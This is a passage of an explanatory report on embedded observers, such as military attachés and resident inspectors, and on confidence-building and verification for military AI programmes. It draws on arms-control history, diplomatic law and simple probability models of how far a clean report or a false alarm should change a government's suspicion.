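# Embedded observers and transparency measures for military AI programmes

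## What are embedded observers, and what would they look for in a military AI programme?

Embedded observers are people whom one state sends, with the host's consent, to work for a sustained period at or near another state's military or technical sites and report home. Examples include military attachés at embassies, officers on liaison missions and inspectors who live beside a missile plant. Governments accept them because a state cannot easily prove that it is not hiding a military programme, and a rival that cannot rule one out tends to prepare for the worst. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this even harder to prove, because most of an AI programme is software and much of it also serves civilian industry.

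Arms control negotiators faced this difficulty before AI. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept; as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, neither came from a seismologist. The treaty agreed later that year did not cover underground tests. Daley expects no better for AI. "We will not prove the negative," he writes, and he would settle for detecting serious cheating early enough to respond.

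### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, gives the best-known account of why such doubt is dangerous. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so each protects itself, and many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. This security dilemma can trap even states that only want to be left alone.

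Suppose that states A and B must each decide whether to build a secret AI weapon. Each would most like neither to build. Its second choice is to be the only builder, its third is for both to build, and its last is to hold back while the other builds. (Jervis takes this ordering from Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if nobody leaves his post to chase a rabbit.) If these outcomes score 4, 3, 2 and 1, and *p* is A's estimate of the probability that B is holding back, then A's expected score is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, for holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, for building. Holding back is better only if *p* is above one half, so two states that both prefer mutual restraint will still build if each thinks the other is more likely to build than to hold back.

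An observer's reports can change *p*. How much they must change it depends on how much A would lose by wrongly trusting B, which Jervis considered the strongest driver of the dilemma. If the worst outcome scores −5 instead of 1, A has to be more than seven-eighths sure that B will hold back before it does the same. A government that expects a lead in AI to be decisive is in roughly that position.

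Observers can do less if each state would most like to be the only builder. That preference swaps the two highest scores and turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which building scores one point more than not building for any value of *p*. In a single round, even the most reassuring report would not change A's choice. Knowing what the other side is doing becomes useful again if the game repeats indefinitely, because each state can then respond to cheating by cheating in turn.

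Jervis also thought that the dilemma eases when states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. A peaceful state then gets advance warning if its rival cannot disguise the weapons it is acquiring and if acquiring them takes a fair amount of time, "as it almost always does". Much of an observer's value depends on those two conditions, and AI weakens both.

Even an accurate report soon goes out of date, however. A state cannot credibly guarantee that it will stay peaceful, as Jervis noted in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, so a clean report this year is weak evidence of how a new leadership would act in five years. Rosato (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. On that view, observers might moderate a rivalry but could not end it.

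### Kinds of observer

Observers differ in how long they stay, what entitles them to be there and how much the host lets them see.

| Observer | Length of stay | Legal basis | Depth of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military attaché | A posting, usually of years | Accreditation to an embassy | Whatever an officer can lawfully see, hear and read; military sites by invitation |
| Exercise observer | Days | Invitation under an agreement on openness | A programme that the host draws up |
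| Liaison officer | Months or years | Accreditation to a foreign military command | Agreed rights to travel and observe |
| Visiting inspector | Hours or days | A right of inspection under an agreement | A named site or area, less its restricted points |
| Resident inspector | Years | A treaty or similar agreement | Continuous checks at or beside one site |

An attaché is a serving officer who openly gathers and reports military information by lawful means, within the limits of diplomatic law. Liaison officers usually work as a standing team, called a liaison mission. Exercise observers and visiting inspectors leave too soon to count as embedded in the strict sense, but governments often offer them instead.

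Exercise observers and visiting inspectors differ largely in who controls the visit. The *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986; U.S. Department of State text), agreed by thirty-five states, set rules for both. Once a land exercise reached 17,000 troops, the host had to invite every other participating state to send up to two observers, who could be staff from its embassy. The host set the daily schedule, supplied the equipment, approved any binoculars the observers brought and could keep observers away from restricted sites. Inspectors came at their own government's demand, and the host had to accept up to three inspections a year, but no more than one from any single state. A team of up to four inspectors could enter the country within 36 hours of the request and spend 48 hours in the area it had named, although it also had to stay out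 of sensitive points.

Resident inspectors stay far longer, but they may still have limited access. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 let the United States and the Soviet Union each keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and at Magna in Utah. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, they could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter around the clock for up to 13 years, but they could not enter the plant itself. The Americans at Votkinsk could weigh, measure and image large railcars on their way out, and eight times a year they could look inside a missile's canister. This was enough to check whether banned missiles were leaving the plant, but it would have been poor access for finding out what the engineers inside were designing.

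### Confidence-building and verification

The Stockholm rules combined two distinct activities, confidence-building and verification. A confidence-building measure makes military activity more visible or predictable without limiting forces. *Transparency and Confidence-Building*, a page by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), describes the purpose as preventing or reducing "ambiguities and suspicions". UNODA's *Military CBMs* gives exchanged calendars of military activities and hotlines between commanders as typical examples. *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), a United Nations report by government experts, defines verification as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations.

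Unlike confidence-building, verification needs a rule to check. An attaché who reports that a base looks quiet may reassure his own government, but he has verified nothing, because nobody had promised that the base would be quiet. The two overlap, though. *Arms Control Verification*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists building confidence among the aims of verification, and a promise to be open can itself be checked. Inspectors under the Stockholm Document, for example, checked whether states had announced their exercises as agreed.

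For AI, the distinction determines what an observer could be asked to do. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) suggest that the time for arms control may not have come, since governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They point to confidence-building measures as a tool that does not depend on agreed limits. An observer sent as part of such a measure could watch, ask questions and describe what they saw. Verification would begin only once there was a commitment to verify, such as Daley's test case, in which the United States and China declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation. People on site could matter a great deal under such an agreement because, as Scher and Thiergart argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), physical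 inspections can often replace technical checks that do not yet work.

### The parts of a military AI programme

Fujimoto and Benz count as military AI any system that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. This definition covers different activities in different countries because, as Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) observe in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, some militaries also police, guard borders and provide disaster relief, while others keep to the battlefield. Persi Paoli and colleagues find uses for AI in command, intelligence, autonomous vehicles, logistics and training, so a programme may involve no weapons.

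Most such programmes have the same parts:

- People: the engineers, officers and contractors who build and run the systems.
- Data: the imagery, sensor recordings and logs from which a system learns.
- Compute: the chips and data centres that train and run it.
- Trained models: the files of numbers, called weights, that training produces.
- Integration: the software and equipment that connect a model to a weapon or a command system.
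- Testing: trials in simulation and in the field.
- Doctrine: the rules and habits that govern how commanders use the result.

The parts of a military AI programme are seldom in one place, so an observer usually could not see all of it by visiting a single site. The US military's Joint All-Domain Command and Control effort, which Fujimoto and Benz describe, aims to connect information from every branch of the forces so that commanders can decide faster. AI is used mainly in the middle of that process, to sort and analyse sensor data. Several private companies are building the tools, and one part of the effort connects them to the command of nuclear forces.

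Compute leaves the largest physical traces. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips needs power, cooling and networking, and the chips come through a concentrated supply chain. Daley considers all of these promising for monitoring. Field tests of drones or vehicles occupy ranges and airspace. Hiring and publications can reveal the people involved. Integration leaves a trace when it requires a new sensor or airframe, but may leave none when it is done through a software update. Doctrine is written on paper, but it shows in how units train.

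Models and data can be copied quickly. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a link of 100 gigabits per second can copy in under three minutes. A system's purpose can also change quickly. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), expect that militaries could convert civilian AI systems in hours, rather than the months older conversions took, because the change depends more on software and data than on specialised hardware. Their example is a crop-monitoring drone network that could be used for battlefield reconnaissance or strikes after small adjustments.

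The missile inspectors at Votkinsk had an easier task. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on the banned SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the permitted SS-25, so the 20-centimetre difference could help inspectors tell them apart. Fujimoto and Benz stress that older verification relied on physical measurements like this, which trained experts could confirm independently. They find no equivalent measurement for AI that would reveal a harmful outcome in advance.

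Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* traces the trouble to dual use, the property of a technology that serves both civilian and military purposes, and divides it into two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. Integration, in a different sense from the engineering one above, is how deeply a technology is built into a state's civilian economy and military enterprise. Low distinguishability forces an observer to look more closely, and high integration means that a closer look exposes more secrets unrelated to the suspicion. AI has low distinguishability and high integration, which is why Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control.

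That verdict seems right for models but too sweeping for a whole programme. Daley places large clusters between missile silos, which are easy to identify and count, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer or a biological agent. Vaynman and Volpe themselves think governments could make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, for instance by requiring it to run on distinct hardware.

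### Four suspicions

A government that sends an observer may have any of four suspicions in mind, and they call for different evidence.

A state may suspect that another state has a covert programme, meaning military work that it conceals or disguises as something else. Observers can confirm this by finding the programme. Failing to find it is weaker evidence that no programme exists, and the strength of that evidence depends on coverage, which is the probability that the programme, if there is one, is somewhere the observers can reach. Major powers plainly have military AI, so they worry about particular efforts that their rivals haven't disclosed.

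Observers can check a suspicion that the programme is larger than declared only if there is a declaration to compare it with. The work is then mostly counting, which is well suited to chips and data centres. But the same cluster can serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military work, as Daley notes, so a count of chips at a shared site gives only an upper limit on the military share. Size is also an unreliable guide to capability. More efficient training gets more out of the same chips, and some models gain new abilities from extra computation when they are used, with no new training run to declare.

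Observers can't accuse a programme of doing something forbidden unless a rule forbids it. If two states agreed that a person must approve every strike, a drone that obeys the rule and one that breaks it could look identical on the runway and differ only in a few lines of software. An observer would therefore need access to the system's inner workings, and even years spent at the gate would not replace that access. The United Nations experts warned in 2007 that with dual-use items, efforts to break an obligation "may not be detectable or confirmable as illicit".

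Last, a government may fear that the other side is about to use what it has. Attachés and liaison officers have long dealt with this concern, and they are better placed to address it than an inspector at a data centre because they live near enough to military life to notice when it changes. Armed drones still need fuel, munitions and service crews before an attack, and those preparations remain visible. A cyber weapon or a new piece of command software may need nothing that anyone could see from outside. Time is also short. Daley remarks that a monitoring scheme that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Yet a mistake here could do the most harm. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right, and a government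 that wrongly believes its rival is about to launch a disarming strike may attack first.

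## What can a military attaché see and report?

Rival states can exchange military attachés without negotiating a new agreement, because diplomatic law already provides for the post. But no general rule entitles attachés to enter a barracks, a laboratory or a data centre, so what they see depends largely on what the host shows them, publishes or fails to hide.

### The post and its daily work

An attaché is a go-between as well as an observer. The Danish Ministry of Defence's *Defence attachés and military advisers* describes Denmark's attachés as the ministry's "eyes and ears" abroad and as the host country's point of contact on defence. They also help Danish defence companies find foreign partners.

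A small country may assign one attaché to several states. According to *Office of the Defence Attaché* (Embassy of Switzerland in Beijing, 2026), a single Swiss attaché is accredited to China, North Korea, Japan and South Korea. The attaché follows military developments in all four, reports mainly to the defence ministry at home, tells the hosts about Switzerland's own forces, advises the ambassador and accompanies official visitors. These duties leave little time to look for a hidden programme in any one country.

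Much of an attaché's job is maintaining contacts. *Defence Attaché Operations* (Swiss Armed Forces, 2025) stresses direct access to defence ministries and general staffs as important for recognising a crisis early. Attachés also attend many receptions. Truman Smith, who became the US Army's attaché in Berlin in 1935, found them "very trying and very boring", but they could produce useful information. According to Koch's *The Role of US Army Military Attaches Between the World Wars*, German officers routinely volunteered sensitive information about rearmament to the British attaché, Kenneth Strong, because they thought another war with Britain would ruin Germany.

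Attachés need an invitation to visit bases and weapons factories. The host chooses the date and route and usually provides an escort. Some governments also restrict such visits by law, as the United States does for Chinese officers.

American army attachés in the 1920s and 1930s mostly reported narrow facts, such as the number of men in a motorised rifle regiment or the specifications of a new 105-millimetre gun. Koch found these reports surprisingly accurate. The attachés were sometimes badly wrong about matters that nobody could count. In 1934 the attaché in Berlin reported that Germany was about to restore its monarchy under the leadership of Erich Ludendorff, a First World War commander.

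### The attaché's legal position

The main rules are in the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. Denza, in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, writes that states largely observe it and that nearly all have joined, so it covers almost any pair of rivals.

Article 3 lists the functions of an embassy, which include finding out about conditions and developments in the host country "by all lawful means" and reporting on them to the government at home. Reporting on the host's army is therefore a legitimate part of an attaché's job.

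However, the Convention does not define lawful means, and Article 41 obliges diplomats to respect the host's laws. In practice, this lets the host decide much of what an attaché may do. For example, an attaché can read defence contracts that the government publishes, but breaks the law by obtaining the same documents if the government has made them a state secret. A host can therefore make its AI programme harder to observe by classifying more of it, without breaching the Convention.

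Article 7 generally lets a state appoint whomever it likes to its embassy staff, but the host may require the names of military, naval and air attachés in advance, for its approval. The host could therefore turn down a machine-learning specialist. The sending state could try appointing the same person as a civilian science counsellor, who does not need approval under that article, but a civilian would probably get fewer invitations from the general staff.

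Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets the host declare any diplomat *persona non grata*, or unwelcome, at any time and without giving a reason. The sending state then has to recall the person or end their duties at the embassy. Because Articles 29 and 31 protect diplomats from arrest and criminal prosecution, expulsion is the host's main remedy against an attaché who breaks the law. The host can also expel an attaché who has broken no law but has learned more than it wanted. Hosts hold back mostly because the other government is likely to expel one of their attachés in return.

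Article 26 grants diplomats freedom to travel, subject to the host's laws on zones that it closes or regulates for national security. The article sets no limit on the size or number of those zones. (The liaison missions in Cold War Germany had travel rights under separate agreements.) Even outside the zones, freedom to travel does not include a right of entry, so an attaché may drive past a commercial data centre, but its owner can refuse to let them in.

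The host has much less control over what the attaché writes. Article 27 protects an embassy's official correspondence, so the host may not lawfully open or censor a report. A government would have little reason to be reassured by a favourable report that the host could have edited.

### What American attachés noticed between the world wars

The years between the world wars are a good test of whether attachés notice new technology, because several armed forces were developing new ways of fighting and historians can now read the reports. In *Uncovering Ways of War*, Mahnken (2002) used formerly classified reports by American attachés and other officers to trace what the United States learned about military developments in Japan, Germany and Britain. The book's nine case studies examine how well army and navy intelligence understood these countries' innovations between 1918 and 1941 (Forest,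 2003, *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years*).

In Germany, talented American attachés with close ties to German officers learned some of the country's most closely held military secrets, but American intelligence still poorly understood German air doctrine and Germany's work on ballistic and cruise missiles. It did worse in Japan, because of Japanese secrecy and American preconceptions about how the Japanese fought. In some of the nine cases the Americans missed a new technology or doctrine completely, and in others they collected accurate information without seeing why it mattered.

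Forest reports that Mahnken found three patterns behind these failures. Intelligence organisations were more inclined to follow established weapons than to search for new ones. They were also better at spotting small changes to weapons proven in war than at understanding technology or doctrine not yet used in combat. And they recognised an innovation more easily if their own services were exploring it too.

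These patterns are fairly encouraging for AI targeting, which armed forces have already used in war and many are developing. An attaché from one of those forces should know roughly what to look for. The patterns are much less encouraging for a use of AI that the attaché's own service has never considered or has tried and abandoned, and a covert programme might well involve such a use.

Japanese aviation shows how much an attaché's access depended on the host government. Pyke (2017) describes Japan as extraordinarily open in the 1920s. When the American naval attaché wrote to ask the Japanese Navy Ministry how many aircraft were available and how many naval air stations it had or planned, the ministry answered in full. Americans toured aircraft factories without being hurried past anything important, and the workmen and designers answered direct questions. Reports from this period were accurate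 on everything from pilots to raw materials, including Japan's continued dependence on foreign designs.

Japan tightened its secrecy in the early 1930s and closed its air stations and factories to the Americans when war with China began in 1937. According to Pyke's *Blinded by the Rising Sun?*, attachés then relied on official press releases and chance sightings, and filled the gaps with the old belief that the Japanese could only copy. When the Americans learned of the G3M, a capable long-range bomber of Japanese design, one report described it as a copy of a German Junkers aircraft and another as a Heinkel with Junkers ailerons. Pyke found only one report from the naval attaché's office between 1930 and 1937 that emphasised Japan's growing inventiveness, and it was a translation of a Soviet book.

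The Americans made a subtler mistake about the Zero, the fighter that Japan's navy used in 1941. A captured Japanese bomber pilot explained that the Zero was meant to dive on an enemy, climb away and dive again, without much aerobatic fighting. He was describing how the navy intended to use the aircraft, but the Americans wrongly concluded that it could not manoeuvre well.

Better access would not have prevented all of these errors, since the Americans had excellent intelligence on another new aircraft, the B5N attack bomber, and still did not treat it as evidence that Japan had stopped copying. But they still judged Japan's industry accurately after they lost access. They saw that shortages of machine tools, skilled workers and raw materials would prevent Japan from replacing its aircraft in a long war, and Pyke thinks this judgement mattered more than their errors about particular aircraft.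 Similarly, an attaché could probably judge a country's supply of chips, electricity and engineers for AI much better than the quality of its models.

Historians disagree about whether the reports made any difference at home. According to Forest, Mahnken found that information from Germany and Britain helped shape the doctrine and organisation of American tank forces, and that observing Japanese landings in China influenced the design of American landing craft. Koch, writing earlier, saw no evidence that attachés' reports had influenced American weapons or strategic planning before the war, and described most of the reports as forgotten in the files. They may differ partly because Koch was writing about army attachés, while Mahnken covered army and navy intelligence as a whole.

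Training may explain some of the failures. Smith had two weeks of preparation before he went to Berlin, most of it on codes and finance. Swiss attachés now train for six months. But not all attachés were poorly trained, and some reported well. A review in *Reviews in History* credits the historian Matthew Seligmann's *Spies in Uniform* with establishing that Britain's attachés in Germany before 1914 were credible and accurate. They covered subjects including aviation and motor vehicles, both fairly new at the time.

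Mahnken studied innovations that took place, so his cases can show what attachés missed but not how often they raised false alarms. This omission matters a great deal because false alarms can increase suspicion. Koch describes one from October 1934, when Colonel Jacob Wuest, Smith's predecessor in Berlin, returned from a drive around Germany and predicted imminent war. He had seen real military activity, and Germany was rearming, but the war was almost five years away. The American ambassador dismissed the warning as too vague. If a more nervous government had received it, the attaché's presence might have made matters worse.

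### Statistical evidence

A brief search found no quantitative study of whether exchanging attachés makes conflict less likely or increases trust. The nearest work concerns broader kinds of military cooperation. Kinne (2020), in *The Defense Cooperation Agreement Dataset (DCAD)*, provides data on defence cooperation agreements, but two states can have such an agreement without attachés, and vice versa.

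A study by the political scientist Carol Atkinson comes closer to measuring personal contact. As PoliSciData summarises it, she collected data on American military contacts with more than 160 states from 1972 to 2000 and used duration models to estimate how those contacts changed the chance that a state would move towards liberal politics at a given time. Even a strong result would not show that the contacts had made two governments less suspicious of each other.

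Any study of attachés would also have to account for selection, because governments do not choose at random where to send them. Suppose that 2% of 100 friendly pairs of states have a crisis each year, that 20% of 100 hostile pairs do, and that attachés have no effect on these rates. If 90 of the friendly pairs and 30 of the hostile pairs exchange attachés, the crisis rate will average 6.5% among pairs with attachés and about 18% among pairs without them. A researcher who ignored selection would conclude that attachés prevent almost two-thirds of crises.

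Governments may also do the opposite and send attachés mainly to the countries that worry them. If only 30 of the friendly pairs but 90 of the hostile pairs exchange attachés, the same attachés, who have no effect, will appear to cause crises. The crisis rate will be 15.5% among pairs that exchange them and about 4% among pairs that don't. Controlling for how friendly two states are would help, but researchers cannot measure that very well. They would get more convincing evidence by studying posts that closed for reasons unrelated to the host, such as a budget cut at home, and checking whether relations changed afterwards.

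### An example: AI targeting software

An attaché might be posted to a country whose army is introducing software that finds possible targets in drone video and ranks them for the artillery. The army may have announced the project but published few details.

*China's Anti-Access Strategy in Historical and Theoretical Perspective* (Mahnken, 2011) describes signs that an attaché might look for. An armed force that is only speculating about a new way of fighting tends to form study groups and collect information about foreign work. If it goes further, it runs tests. Once it starts fielding the new system, it sets up units, revises its doctrine, creates career paths, changes what its military colleges teach and practises in the field.

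Mahnken applied this scheme to China's anti-ship ballistic missile, using open sources. A Chinese handbook published in 2004 described five ways of using the missile against aircraft carrier groups, and people linked to one engineering college in Xi'an had written most of the available technical articles about it. Targeting software would leave some of the same kinds of evidence.

| Source | What the attaché could learn | What would remain uncertain |
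|---|---|---|
| Exercises | Which units have the software, how fast they find targets and who approves them | Whether units would use it in the same way in war |
| Procurement notices | Suppliers, prices, delivery dates and the number of terminals | Classified contracts and work done inside the army |
| Doctrine | Who may approve a strike and what staffs learn about the software | Whether commanders follow the rules under pressure |
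| Recruitment | Which units want data engineers and whether the army has created a career for them | What the recruits work on once they arrive |
| Conversation | Whether officers trust the software and what they complain about | Whether the speaker is well informed, boasting or passing on an official line |

Besides listing equipment, an attaché at an exercise could report, without seeing any code, that targeting has sped up and that less time is available for human review. Suppose a command post sent 10 targets an hour to the guns last year and sends 60 this year. Two officers share the work of approving them, and each target needs one approval. The officers have 120 minutes between them each hour, so the most time they can spend on each target, on average, has fallen from 12 minutes to two.

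But that calculation describes one exercise on one day, which the host may have arranged for visitors. Operators could be free to change the requirement for human approval in wartime. The attaché would not learn how often the software mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one, or what data the developers trained it on. The supplier might replace the model a week later, and the screens would look the same. Talking to operators would not settle these points either. An operator who says the unit always checks the software's suggestions is describing a practice, as the captured bomber pilot was, and the software may be able to do much more.

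The attaché also has to recognise what is worth reporting. Mulligan (2026) warns in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that intelligence officers without AI training may hear something valuable and fail to pass it on, because the jargon is unfamiliar and the range of relevant topics is so wide. He is writing about officers who recruit secret sources, but an attaché at a reception faces the same difficulty. Mulligan does not think intelligence officers need deep technical knowledge. He recommends giving them all basic training and regularly updated lists of what the government wants to know.

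With that preparation, the attaché could confirm that the targeting programme exists and estimate how widely the army has adopted it. A second programme that the army had never announced might not appear in any of the five sources. The attaché also could not establish that the software never selects and attacks a target by itself, which is probably what the home government most wants to know.

### Reassuring presence or licensed collector?

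Governments that send attachés often describe them as builders of trust. The Swiss Armed Forces say that willingness to share information is an expression of confidence that depends on permanent contacts. On this view, an attaché reassures mainly by being present. Officers on both sides know whom to call when something looks alarming, and a government planning an attack might not want a foreign officer living in its capital.

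A host's security service is likely to see an attaché as a spy it cannot arrest. In the 1930s, Japan increasingly treated visiting Western officers and aviation experts as spies. Even some ambassadors saw their own attachés this way. Koch recounts that William Dodd, the American ambassador in Berlin at the time, thought spying was his attachés' real mission and complained that they were bad at it and too impressed by German military discipline.

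Dodd's complaint about sympathy points to a weakness in the friendlier view. A suspicious government will discount a favourable report from an officer who seems to have grown fond of the host. In 1923 the head of American army intelligence even doubted whether attachés should speak the local language, because he feared fluency might make them less objective. A host with nothing to hide gains less from a sympathetic attaché than from one who has searched hard for evidence against it and found none.

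A host may also tell an attaché something it wants the other side to know. Larry Wortzel was the US Army's attaché in Beijing in 1996, when the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan in response to Chinese missile tests. In testimony that Mahnken quotes, Wortzel recalled that a senior Chinese officer put an arm around his shoulder and told him that China would sink the carriers with ballistic missiles. The officer presumably expected him to report it. By late 2009, US naval intelligence judged that such a missile was close to operational.

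The host also has practical reasons to tolerate a collector. Its security service knows who the attaché is and can watch where they go, which is harder with an unidentified spy. The host wants to keep its own attachés in the other capital, too. These benefits shrink when the host has a real secret to protect or a weakness it does not want a rival to exploit.

Sending a warning through an attaché may also be harder when the capability is AI. Wortzel said he did not know whether China had been working on the missile before 1996, but American intelligence could later look for flight tests and launchers. An officer who boasted about a new targeting model would give an attaché far less to follow up, and the government at home might be unable to tell a real capability from a bluff.

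## How much should an observer's report reassure, and what does access cost the host?

If an observer reports no sign of a covert programme, a government should become less suspicious of its rival, though often by less than it might expect. The change should depend mainly on how much of the rival country the observer could reach. Wider access is also riskier for the host, because an observer who can check for a covert programme can usually learn other useful things too.

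### What a clean report is worth

Suppose state A suspects state B of running a covert AI programme and sends an observer, who finds nothing. Let *p* be A's estimate, before the visit, of the probability that the programme exists. (In the stag hunt described earlier, *p* was the probability that B was holding back.) Let *d* be the chance that the observer would detect the programme if it existed. The observer has to reach the programme and then recognise it, so *d* is coverage multiplied by the chance of recognition.

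Assume for now that observers never raise false alarms. B might have a programme that the observer missed, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or it might have no programme at all, which has probability 1 − *p*. Both lead to a clean report. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, gives A's updated suspicion as the probability of a missed programme divided by the total probability of a clean report:

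updated suspicion = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

If A starts with a suspicion of 0.30, coverage is 0.5 and the chance of recognition is 0.8, then *d* is 0.4 and a clean report lowers A's suspicion to about 0.20. Of 100 countries in B's position, 30 would have a covert programme, and observers would catch 12 of these and miss 18. The other 70 would have none, so there would be 88 clean reports, of which 18, or about 20%, would be wrong.

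A could send the observer back to the same sites. If the observer has an independent 80% chance on each visit of recognising whatever is within reach, a second clean visit lowers suspicion to 18.2% and a third to 17.8%. More visits cannot lower it below about 17.6%, because there was a 50% chance from the start that the programme, if it existed, was somewhere else. Wider coverage lowers suspicion much more, as the table shows for the same starting suspicion and chance of recognition.

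| Coverage | Suspicion after one clean visit | Lowest suspicion after endless clean visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26.5% | 25.5% |
| 0.5 | 20.5% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 15.9% | 11.4% |
| 0.9 | 10.7% | 4.1% |

A resident inspector who spends years at one gate gets very good at recognising what comes through it, but adds no coverage elsewhere. That may not be enough to reassure a nervous government. The state in the stag hunt that had to be more than seven-eighths sure of its rival would need its suspicion to fall below 12.5%. If its suspicion started at 30%, *d* would have to be above two-thirds. An observer with an 80% chance of recognition could provide that in one visit only if coverage were above 83%.

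All these figures are illustrative. Coverage and recognition are hard to estimate for any covert programme, and both may be low for one that is mostly software.

### False alarms

An observer may also report a programme that does not exist, perhaps after mistaking a heavily guarded commercial data centre for a military one. Suppose that observers raise the alarm in 40% of countries that have a covert programme and in 5% of countries that don't. If A's prior suspicion is 30%, then 100 countries produce 12 correct alarms and 3.5 false ones on average, so an alarm means about a 77% chance that the country has a covert programme. If A's prior suspicion is only 5%, they produce two correct alarms and 4.75 false ones, and the chance is about 30%. A government that acted on the second alarm as readily as the first would often accuse an innocent country.

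The risk of at least one false alarm also grows with the number of reports. An embedded observer who reports every month, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of accusing an innocent host at least once in a year, and the host can calculate this too. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, leave false alarms out of their model of arms agreements, but they note that a higher rate of false alarms would make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state that kept its promises might still be punished.

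### Chosen sites, refusals and fixed opinions

The host often decides the coverage figure used in the formula. A host with something to hide will leave it off the itinerary, so coverage can be far lower than the share of sites visited. If the observer picks five of ten plausible sites at random, coverage is 0.5, but it may be close to zero if the host picks them. At a coverage of 0.05, a clean report would lower A's suspicion only from 30% to 29%.

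A refusal to allow a visit is also evidence, but its strength depends on how often innocent hosts refuse. Suppose that 80% of guilty hosts would refuse. If only 5% of innocent hosts would, a refusal should raise A's suspicion from 30% to 87%. If 40% of innocent hosts would refuse, because they have other secrets to protect, the same refusal should raise it only to 46%.

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, senior American officials mistook Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspections for a sign of guilt. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. Inspectors had good reason to examine the office because it was responsible for hiding weapons work, but it also protected Saddam's life while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him.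 Some intelligence analysts suggested that fear for the regime's security might also explain the obstruction.

The same episode shows what happens when officials stop treating a lack of evidence as informative. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing the weapons. The shortage of direct evidence didn't surprise them, because they thought Iraq was good at concealment. In the formula, this amounts to setting *d* close to zero, so clean reports barely change *p*.

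Officials who begin with strong views will also change their minds less. With *d* at 0.4, a clean report lowers an official's confidence in B's guilt only from 90% to 84%. Some officials will not change their minds at all. UN peacekeepers in Cyprus reported on military building work along the buffer zone, where the two sides were allowed to repair fortifications but not improve them. Lindley (2006), in *Promoting Peace with Information*, found that the two sides were so suspicious of each other that sometimes no report from the peacekeepers could calm their fears.

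### When more information calms a dispute

Lindley studied four UN peacekeeping missions, including the one in Cyprus, and the Concert of Europe, the system of great-power meetings that began in 1814. Information calmed fears best in Namibia and Cambodia. Before Cambodia's 1993 election, some voters believed pencils in the polling booths contained radio beacons that would reveal their choices to satellites. UN broadcasts dispelled such rumours, and turnout reached about 90%. On the Golan Heights, Israel and Syria learned little from UN inspections because both already knew a great deal about each other's forces.

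Lindley concludes that transparency works best in a "Goldilocks zone", where people have some mistaken fears but do not hold them too deeply, and where few other sources compete to inform them. Rivalry over AI probably falls outside that zone because, although there is plenty of uncertainty, major powers have large intelligence services and vocal politicians who will offer their own interpretation of anything an observer reports. Lindley thinks information can still help there, though with difficulty. The successes he describes also involved poorly informed voters rather than defence ministries, so they may not carry over.

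Even so, Lindley sees few risks in adding transparency, but Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord found that it often made matters worse. Their article *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, examined seven crises between the War of 1812 and the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. Neither side wanted war in any of them, but four ended in war.

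One example is the 1967 crisis between Egypt and Israel. Israel's press and politics were open, and newspapers gave the most space to its leaders' belligerent statements and to public disagreement about how to respond. The Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could find support in all this for whatever he already believed, including that he could safely prolong the crisis. In 1898, when Britain and France were disputing territory on the Upper Nile, newspapers in both countries also stressed hostile remarks over conciliatory ones. The two governments avoided war partly by negotiating in secret.

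These cases are more relevant to a free press than to an embedded observer, whose report normally goes to one government in private. They would be more relevant to observers if a government published such reports or if officials leaked the most alarming parts. Finel and Lord also studied only disputes that became crises, so their sample leaves out any disputes that transparency defused early.

Information can lead to conflict even when everyone interprets it correctly. Lord argues in a later book, discussed in FAS's *The Limits of Transparency*, that some disputes come from real conflicts of interest, and that learning about another state's forces "may show vulnerability and encourage aggression by the strong against the weak". An accurate report that reassures one state may therefore endanger the other.

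### The transparency-security trade-off

This danger is central to Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why states so seldom limit their weapons by agreement. They point out that rivals could save the expense of arming by negotiating the outcome that an arms race would have produced anyway. The usual explanation for why rivals don't do this, that each fears the other would cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state can show that it isn't cheating by letting its rival look. States must therefore have some reason for not wanting to do so.

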